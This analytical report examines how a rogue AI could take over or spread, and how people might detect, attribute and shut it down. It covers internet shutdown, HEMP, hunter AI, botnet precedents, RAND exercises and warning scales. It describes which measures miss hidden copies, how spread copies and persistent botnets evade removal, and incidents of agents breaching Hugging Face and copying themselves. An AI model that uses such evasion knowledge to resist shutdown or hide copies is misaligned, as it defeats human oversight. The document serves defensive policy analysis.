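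McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, challenged the assumption that the machines' own heat would limit them. Slower machines could stay cooler. Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace regrowth. At those rates, consuming all of it would take at least a decade, and satellites would show forests disappearing even if temperatures rose little.

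*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes effective defences against such machines as feasible but says they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy replied to Freitas that a defensive shield would itself be dangerous.

Nobody has built anything like these machines. Freitas thought they were highly unlikely to arise by accident, since a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work. Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he and Chris Phoenix had concluded that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines, because systems that don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. That removes the commercial reason to build them and makes an accident much less likely, but somebody could still build them as a weapon. An AI would have to build them without an existing industry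 that made something similar.

### Unlimited time after losing control

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI could take as long as it liked once people had lost control. This argument depends on how hard it is to win control. The group points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only have to break people's will or ability to resist. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about 0.01%.

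The example is weaker than it looks because Germany already had a large army fighting in the Netherlands, and soldiers and officials to occupy it afterwards. In the following months, German bombing killed about 0.09% of Britain's population, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch also regained their freedom within five years because other countries were still fighting. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside its control could help the people under it. But it would first have to win everywhere, and one city's surrender is little evidence of how hard that would be.

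The argument is much stronger once an AI has already taken control. The greenhouse gas route is difficult mainly because people would notice the factories and shut them down. An AI in full control could build them openly over a century and take as long as it needed to find isolated communities. Most of the obstacles RAND describes would make it harder for an AI to defeat people, so they would provide little protection after it had done so.

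Extinction would not be inevitable even if the AI had unlimited time. The AI would have to keep people from regaining control, and no government has controlled a large population for anything like a million years, although a program can be copied and so need not die as rulers do. It would also need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it. Based on the industrial calculations, competition for land or energy could be one.

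People would have to lose control of AI before it could do this kind of damage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing such a loss of control, and that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

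## The technical means of shutting down a system that has spread

People could regain control of an AI that had spread if they shut down its copies faster than it made new ones. If every copy is in one data centre, the staff there can shut them all down. Stopping copies spread across many companies and countries requires broader measures, which also shut down more of the systems that everyone else depends on.

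| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | One running copy | Other copies; programs left on other machines | Unfinished work |
| Withdraw credentials | Use of known accounts and keys | Accounts and keys that nobody has found | Lockouts for legitimate users |
| Cut power to a data centre | Every copy in the building | Copies elsewhere; weights stored on disks | Service to all the site's customers |
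| Have cloud providers remove copies | Copies on rented machines | Private and hijacked machines; providers that won't help | Wrongly suspended customers |
| Isolate a national network | Most traffic across the border | Copies already inside; satellite links | Much of the country's trade and communication |
| Shut down the internet | Most long-distance copying and coordination | Copies that keep running locally; private links | Economic harm worldwide |
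| Destroy hardware | Copies on that hardware, permanently | Machines that nobody has located | Deaths, possibly war, and lost computing power |

### Stopping copies in known places

Staff can end a process within seconds, but someone can start the same model again. A large company also may not know everywhere the model is running, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach. *AI #179 Part 2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays a reporter's note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model behind that breach permanently deactivated. A developer can promise permanent deactivation only if it holds every copy of the model.

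Revoking credentials works best when staff replace all of them at once, because an intruder who still has one powerful credential can use it to create more. But legitimate programs use the same credentials, and those programs stop working until somebody gives them new ones.

Operators can cut the power to a site without knowing which server the copy is on. They also have to turn off the backup batteries and generators, and check the disks before they restart anything. At the earlier price of $5 per chip per hour, a gigawatt site with 570,000 chips would lose $68 million a day in rent, and its customers might lose far more. That is a lot of money to lose on a suspicion, but very little compared with the damage from a national disaster.

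Cloud providers would have to find the copies among their ordinary customers. Suppose, in an invented example, that a million customers rent AI chips, 400 of them are rogue agents with false identities, and a check flags 95% of the rogue accounts and 1% of the honest ones. The providers would suspend 380 rogue accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, and 20 rogue accounts would remain. They could recognise a stolen private model more easily, since no customer should have its file. This doesn't work for a public model, because many customers run it lawfully.

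### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people download the file to computers that the developer cannot access. The developer cannot recall the copies as a car maker recalls faulty cars, because it has no register of who has them. It also cannot send out an update as a software company does, because a file of weights does not check for one. The developer can take down its own download page, and a court can order other websites to take down theirs, but the existing copies still work.

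In 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the file stayed in circulation. A compressed model of 14 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory stick, which uses no electricity and sends no network traffic while unplugged. Even shutting down every running copy of a model would leave such files behind.

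This is a reason to protect the targets as well as the model. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that containing an AI at its source does nothing about open-source AI, while defences that stopped an AI when it tried to do harm would work whoever had released it. Public weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face in July, and nobody can take the weights away from defenders either.

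### Why the number of sites matters

When a model's weights are published, the practical limit on running it is hardware. The large model in the earlier cost estimate needs one server with eight advanced chips, and that server draws about as much power as five electric ovens. Thousands of places could therefore run one copy, but far fewer could run a large number of copies without being noticed.

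A population of 20,000 agents would need about 400 of those servers, which could all be in a corner of one data centre or each be in a different building. If the authorities had a 99% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have a 95% chance of finding all the sites if there were five, and a 2% chance if there were 400. With one server at each of 400 sites, about four would survive on average. If the survivors could double their number every month, they would be back to 400 in under seven months.

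A system that has spread would be easier to shut down if governments knew where the chips were. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor shipments of high-end AI chips, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. The main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states, but the same records would help investigators search for an escaped model. The records would be much less useful if a dangerous model could run on a gaming graphics card.

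Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how states could sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They consider this relatively easy, and it is when the project occupies a few huge sites that satellites can see. However, cutting the power would shut down those same sites without explosives. Bombing makes most sense if the site's government refuses to act, but that is also when bombing is most likely to start a war.

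### Cutting off networks

Egypt's government showed in January 2011 that a country can disconnect from the internet quickly. During mass protests, it ordered internet providers to shut down, and most of the country's networks went offline overnight. One provider stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians used telephone lines to reach providers abroad. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at about $90 million, not counting the wider losses to business.

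That was about 3% of Egypt's output during those days. At the same rate, a worldwide shutdown would cost about $9 billion a day, or $200 billion in a little over three weeks. The true cost would surely be much higher, because banks, hospitals and factories today rely on the internet far more than Egypt's did in 2011.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper from November 2025, Vermeer examines whether a worldwide shutdown would work. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers three things the United States could do alone and at short notice, which are shutting down the internet, using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) and releasing specialised AI tools. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks are probably critical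 to any overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to the global options, not to every measure in the table.

He describes three ways to shut down the internet:

- Routing. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the big companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their announcements at once, almost everything would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
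- Domain names. A worldwide directory translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, other computers would use stored copies for a while, and most lookups would probably fail after a day.
- Physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would be physically impossible in any useful time.

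Vermeer considers the domain-name option more manageable than the routing one, but it would hurt people more than the AI. A capable AI could store the numerical addresses, while most people would not know how to reach their bank's website without its name. He also warns that all three options contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to organise the search.

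A partial shutdown would hinder an AI's copying more than the coordination between its copies. On a route limited to 10 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would again take more than nine days to send, but a one-kilobyte instruction would take about a millisecond. Slowing the network could therefore delay an AI that was still spreading, but do little against one that had finished spreading.

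### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce a pulse that induces damaging voltages in electronics. Vermeer focuses on the first and fastest part of this pulse, which peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which may be enough to destroy small components connected to it.

One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get a weak pulse. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than 75% of the peak. Vermeer uses this figure to estimate how many explosions a country would need.

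| Area to cover at high field strength | Detonations |
|---|---|
| The contiguous United States | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) | About 150 |
| All of the world's land | About 1,500 |

The last row extends his arithmetic. The United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so covering all the land would take most of them. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one ionises the atmosphere and weakens the next pulse until the air recovers.

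Even then, the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth. At 75% of the peak, the one-centimetre antenna would pick up 375 volts outdoors but about 38 inside such a building. Longer wires pick up more voltage, so the power grid is more vulnerable than the servers. The AI might lose its electricity before it lost its chips, but everyone else would lose their electricity too.

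Vermeer concludes that HEMP would make sense only under four conditions:

- The pulse would have to damage or disrupt enough of the electronics it reached, which nobody can establish without setting one off.
- The country would need enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them.
- The attack would have to harm the AI's plans more than it harmed people's efforts to survive and fight back.
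- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from a massive counterattack, although the launches would look exactly like a first strike.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the whole world had to be covered. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut power to that data centre or region instead. That leaves HEMP for cases in which people don't know where the AI is, and they would then also have trouble knowing whether the pulse had worked.

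### Software that hunts software

Vermeer's remaining option is to send out programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to keep it from the AI. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue system. He rates these tools as more likely to work than a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative.

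The hunter AI would have an advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on hijacked machines. But it would have to break into computers and adapt to a clever opponent while remaining under human control, and the restrictions that kept it safe might also prevent it from defeating the rogue AI.

Welchia, a much simpler program, shows what can go wrong. Released in August 2003, this worm broke into Windows computers, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including some belonging to the US Navy and the State Department. Welchia had a built-in expiry date, and Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin an off switch too, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

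### What botnets left behind

Nobody has had to remove an AI from the whole internet, but defenders have spent decades removing botnets. One of the largest and best documented is Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Estimates of the number infected that month ranged from 9 million to 15 million, or around 1% of the world's personal computers.

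*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the response to the Conficker worm. Infected computers looked for new instructions at a different set of 250 web addresses each day. Microsoft, internet registries and researchers formed a working group that registered or blocked those addresses before Conficker's creators could use them. The group made two small mistakes in March 2009, which the creators used to update part of the botnet. The new version had 50,000 possible addresses a day, and infected machines could pass updates directly to each other. The group still mostly cut the creators off, and the creators eventually abandoned the botnet.

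Cleaning the computers went much worse. After six years nearly a million machines were still infected, and Asghari and colleagues found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of them would take about ten years.

| Botnet | Size | Time before the main countermeasure | What remained |
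|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 9–15 million computers, by early estimates | About 3 months | Nearly 1 million after six years, cut off from its authors |
| Rustock | 150,000 to 2.4 million computers | About 5 years | It stopped operating after Microsoft seized its command servers in 2011 |
| Ramnit | 3.2 million computers | About 5 years | New infections within about nine months; a leading banking trojan again by 2017 |
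| Mozi | Up to 1.5 million devices in total | About 4 years | About 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025 |

The sizes are rough, because investigators often count internet addresses and one computer can use several in a week. Microsoft could stop Rustock by seizing the central servers it depended on, but Mozi runs on routers, video recorders and similar devices, each of which can pass the program to others.

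In late 2023 an unknown party sent out an update that removed Mozi from infected devices. Two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found it spreading through old security flaws, with no sign of its original maintainers. The paper's daily count is close to the averages other researchers reported in 2019 and 2022, although the methods differed.

Rustock also shows how little time an operator needs to escape a shutdown. In November 2008 network companies cut off the firm that hosted most of Rustock's command servers. When the firm got back online for a few hours, the operators apparently moved control to servers in Russia. An AI could make such a move at least as quickly.

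### Whether an AI is easier to remove than a worm

Conficker was smaller than a megabyte and ran on ordinary office computers, whose owners had no reason to notice it. Even a small language model takes up thousands of times more space and needs a good graphics card. A large one needs an expensive server, whose owner would soon notice the lost rental income. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that sell access to models can monitor users and cut them off. People who run a publicly available model themselves avoid that supervision but have to find the computing power.

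So it should be easier to stop every running copy of a large model than it was with Conficker. There are fewer machines to search, they draw a lot of power, and professionals look after most of them. Conficker survived largely on neglected computers, but servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars are rarely neglected.

The advantage shrinks if the AI directs a botnet of ordinary malware from a few hundred servers. Shutting down those servers would leave the hijacked devices infected and ready to receive commands, much like the machines Conficker's creators left behind. Another copy of the model, or a human criminal, could take them over later.

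An AI could also change its malware faster than people can. Conficker's creators released five versions in about four and a half months, and the working group only just kept up. If new versions came every hour, a committee that had to agree on each response would always be behind. Defenders would need automated tools, and probably permission to use them without waiting for a meeting.

A capable model small enough to run on home graphics cards would be the hardest to shut down, because each machine could hold the whole system, as each device infected with the Mozi botnet holds the whole program. Removing it might take years.

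### Amodei's warning

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm with a persistent botnet "could be capable" of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not predict that this would happen. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage at length. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

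Taken literally, the warning describes something far beyond any past botnet. Conficker infected about 1% of personal computers through one serious flaw. If a swarm could infect a random 1% of the internet's devices through each new flaw, it would need 69 flaws to reach half of them. That is less far-fetched than it would have been in 2009, because agents can now search for flaws automatically, but defenders can use the same tools. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a complete takeover nearly impossible and told Sabin that it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

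A botnet can be dangerous without infecting half of all devices. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). The operators had used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks. These botnets caused far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei mentions, but they were run by criminals who wanted to rent them out.

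The damage figure is more plausible than the takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did by accident. The 2017 NotPetya attack spread from one Ukrainian maker of accounting software, and the White House estimated that it cost about $10 billion. Twenty attacks of that size would cost about $200 billion.

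"Persistent" is the part of the warning with the best historical support, since infections routinely last for years. But after its developer ended its runs, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could direct a botnet only if it had already copied its weights to other hardware. It could instead install a public model elsewhere, as agents did in Palisade's tests, and leave that weaker model in charge of the botnet.

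A botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage by September 2027 seems possible, though it would go far beyond anything agents have done so far. An AI seems very unlikely to take over the entire internet by then and keep control of it while the world's network operators try to stop it. If the operators found out in time and had the authority to act, they could disconnect most of the large servers it depended on long before anyone had to consider using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP).

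## Whether people would notice, agree and act in time

Every method of shutting down a rogue AI needs somebody to use it. For network operators to disconnect its servers, people have to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to an AI system, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Each step can fail or take too long. The response works if all four steps are completed before the harm becomes irreversible.

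### A fast harm and a slow one

In one hypothetical scenario, rogue agents need six hours to wreck generators at many power stations. In another, an AI-run company's factories make 15 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year for 20 years and let it all escape. The times in the table are invented, although scientists did take about five years to report the rise in emissions of the banned gas CFC-11.

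| Step | Wrecking generators | Releasing the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 minutes | 5 years |
| Attribute | 24 hours | 1 year |
| Decide | 6 hours | 1 year |
| Carry out | 2 hours | 1 year |
| Total delay | 32.5 hours | 8 years |
| Time until the harm is complete | 6 hours | 20 years |

The agents finish damaging the generators more than a day before anybody stops them. Faster attribution alone would not help enough, because the other three steps take 8.5 hours. Suppose instead that operators have standing permission to disconnect their control networks at the first sign of physical damage, whoever is responsible, and take ten minutes to decide. They would then finish disconnecting after 2 hours and 40 minutes, which would save slightly more than half of the generators if the agents work at a steady pace.

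People stop the factories with 12 years to spare, but by then 120 million tonnes of the gas are in the air, enough to cause about 2°C of eventual warming by the earlier formula. Harm that builds up like this has no single deadline, and every year of delay makes the lasting damage worse.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has simulated a fast-moving crisis with people who might have to manage a real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND first ran in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. About a third of the 50 participants across the four runs were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

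In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. The organisers did not say who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

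Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to keep China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight a country while asking for its close cooperation, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could ruin its chance of responding correctly a week later.

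Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But in all four runs they doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. They would also have needed help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign.

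The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some participants thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery.

This is useful evidence about what officials would argue over, but not about how likely the crisis is or how long attribution would take, since the script gave the answer after a week. Real attribution can take longer. In July, OpenAI took 12 days to work out that its own agents might be behind the Hugging Face breach.

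### The outages of November 2026

During the outages of November 2026, people suspected AI before anyone knew the cause. Microsoft's email and office services failed first. On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States, and the following Monday JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down. Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency had trouble the next day.

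On Fox News that Monday evening, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, repeated a technology expert's suspicion that "super intelligence" was behind the outages. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, under this theory, AI programs rewrite and repair their own code faster than older systems can cope with. *US Outages 2026* (Outlook India, 2026) adds that Mullin did not name the expert or offer technical evidence, but said the explanation "kind of makes sense". He was also 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks and called them individually unrelated. He was passing on a theory about accidental software failures, but anyone who saw only the words "super intelligence" could easily have thought he was announcing a rogue AI.

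The companies gave ordinary explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads, and Apple blamed an internal update.

The FAA's case is the best documented. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of 22 regional control centres. Officials said workers had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times before without trouble, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*.

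The trouble began at about 3:30 pm, and flights resumed less than five hours later, at 8:15 pm. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that, to restore flights, L3Harris blocked the site in Arkansas and another in Texas, and the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones as a precaution. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that L3Harris did not name a cause until 30 November, 17 days later, when it blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

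People can evidently stop a failure without understanding it. The engineers only had to know which routers were sending the flood of messages, and those routers stayed in place and were not disguised. An AI that had spread would be much harder to locate, and it might change its methods when engineers blocked one site.

Some officials thought AI had played an indirect part. Senator Mark Warner said that AI finds security flaws so quickly that companies rush to patch many systems at once, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed patching and upgrades of old systems. Rushed patching prompted by AI could well be a real problem, but it doesn't match the published causes well. The FAA's contractor, for instance, was replacing an old copper line because it was due to be discontinued.

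T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time were "statistically improbable" as a coincidence. That depends on how often such failures normally happen. If the country averages one newsworthy outage a week and the outages are independent, the chance of at least one week with six or more in a given year is about 3%. If the average is two a week, the chance is 58%. Reporters also look harder for outages once a few have made the news, which makes a cluster seem more remarkable than it is.

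Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to the opposite error. Companies were saying that they didn't know the cause but that it wasn't a cyberattack, and he asked how they could rule out an attack without knowing the cause. The question is fair, although investigators can sometimes rule out an intruder before they find the bug. A rogue AI could gain days if officials routinely call early failures glitches, but the public will lose patience if officials routinely suspect AI and the cause turns out to be a faulty router.

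### Reasons to leave a system running

Even with a correct diagnosis, the people in charge may decide not to act. But companies can act quickly on little information, at least when the shutdown is their own choice and customers can wait a week. In May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. Staff shut down the whole pipeline within about 75 minutes, days before the FBI publicly named the criminals. Filling stations across the south-east ran dry, and the company took five days to restart the pipeline.

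Hospitals often can't wait for a system to be restored. When the billing company Change Healthcare disconnected its systems after an attack in February 2024, 74% of the hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported direct effects on patient care. Those systems mostly handled insurance claims and payments. If an AI system also scheduled operations, ordered drugs and monitored patients, switching it off could kill people the same day. Shops and employers would also struggle without payment systems, and a country that switched off its air defences during a crisis would be exposed to attack.

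A simple rule shows how much suspicion should be enough. If p is the probability that the system is out of control, D the damage a shutdown would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown, then people should switch off when

p × D > C

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and a shutdown would cost $2 billion, a 2% chance of disaster is enough to justify the shutdown. But if patients died in a needless shutdown, the public would know about the deaths and which minister had ordered it, while a minister who prevented a disaster might never be able to prove it. Officials may therefore wait for much stronger evidence than this calculation requires.

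*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that supplies of food, medicine and power can withstand it. That seems right, and backup systems for these supplies are also worth having in an ordinary blackout or flood.

Rivals complicate the decision further. Suppose two countries run similar systems, and each system that stays on adds 10, in invented units, to each country's expected loss. A country that switches its system off loses 8, plus another 6 if its rival stays on and gets ahead. The table gives country A's expected loss.

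| | Country B switches off | Country B stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Country A switches off | 8 | 24 |
| Country A stays on | 10 | 20 |

Country A does better by switching off its system if it expects B to do the same, and otherwise by leaving it on. In this case, a trustworthy promise could be enough to stop both systems. But if the only country to leave its system on also gains 6 at its rival's expense, its loss falls from 10 to 4, and leaving the system on becomes the better choice whatever the other country does. The two governments would then need inspections and penalties, since each would gain by breaking its promise.

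### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently without any sudden attack. It reasons that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has so far needed human artists and audiences. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

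Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, and a company or country that refuses could fall behind. The resulting losses of human influence also reinforce each other. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can lobby it for rules that suit them. Eventually people might still vote and own shares but have little influence over what happens, even if no AI system ever resisted shutdown or sought power.

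This is the passive loss of control described at the start. The four-step response fails here because there is no single event to detect or culprit to blame, and because the institutions that would have to decide have come to depend on AI. Gruetzemacher calls such a process "slow capture" and distinguishes it from a "cascade event", in which AI systems trigger one another faster than people can intervene. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually.

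Institutions regularly withdraw faulty technology. Regulators worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in March 2019, and US regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless taxi company Cruise about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company's owner later gave up the business. In both cases people had been hurt in public, a regulator had the power to act, and customers had other planes and taxis to use.

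Without those conditions, withdrawal can take decades. The British Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting software in 1999. The software produced false shortfalls, and courts convicted hundreds of branch managers of theft and fraud. For years the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. It was still using Horizon in 2025, long after a court had exposed the faults, because it had no working replacement.

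Withdrawals of faulty technology are good evidence that people would remove an AI system that caused visible accidents, but weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system worked as its owner wished. Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment is about incentives and doesn't establish how fast people would lose influence. Voters could also act while they still have power, for instance by taxing automated companies or reserving some decisions for people.

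### Plans and warning scales

In July 2025, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its own developer, with little independent checking. The report recommended a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular drills at AI companies. RAND cannot require governments or developers to adopt these measures.

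The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a warning scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a coming attack. They list seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and acquiring resources without authorisation, and rate the situation from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | What observers see |
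|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in everyday use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators at once, signs of deliberate concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and large-scale harm |

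The Hugging Face breach is hard to place on this scale. It started in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents did measurable harm to an outside company, which suggests Level 4. The scale also gives little guidance on when to act, and waiting until Level 5 would be far too late. IST's two tabletop exercises examined how well people understood loss of control, but not whether the scale would have given useful warnings.

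Gruetzemacher's framework says more about what to do once an incident has begun. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that disconnect systems automatically and are easy to reset. An adversarial AI would adapt to such measures, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity and would keep each in place until people had confirmed that the threat was gone. If they reconnected too early, hidden copies could start up again. He sorts the measures into three classes:

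- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts networks, groups of data centres or robots.
- Class 2 shuts down power and production, although the shutdown would probably affect billions of people.

Circuit breakers have long been used in other fields. American stock exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, after prices fell by 7%, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. If 10,000 facilities each had an AI circuit breaker that tripped by mistake once in ten years, there would be nearly three false alarms a day. That would be acceptable if each facility could restart within minutes, but a single false Class 2 shutdown could be a catastrophe.

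Gruetzemacher says Class 2 needs extremely confident verification and doubts that anybody could get it quickly. But his framework doesn't cover detection and verification, the steps that took longest in both the generator example and the Hugging Face breach. He presents the framework as a preliminary outline and doesn't report testing it.

### Legal duties and the channel with China

Some laws already require AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

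| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, including the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

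The deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up detection. Even the 24-hour limit is four times as long as the agents in the generator example needed. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt. These laws are more likely to help governments prepare for the next incident than to stop one in progress.

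Fewer laws require developers or operators to keep a way of shutting a system down. Under the AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that helps run critical infrastructure safely, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The duty starts in December 2027 for most such systems. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to require developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

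In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue AI, and thought it would help to set one up before a crisis. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments do not seem to have rehearsed using it publicly. Military channels have a mixed record. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart. A rogue AI would give both governments a stronger reason to talk, provided each believed that the other had not sent it.

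## How likely the whole chain is, and why estimates differ

A slow human response leads to unstoppable harm only if the earlier premises in the chain also hold. To estimate how likely that is, a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the premises. Each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier premises are already true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

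The likelihood of each step depends heavily on whether the earlier steps have already happened. People would probably stop a typical rogue agent, but they would be much less likely to stop one that had already escaped from its developer, hidden its copies and taken control of power stations.

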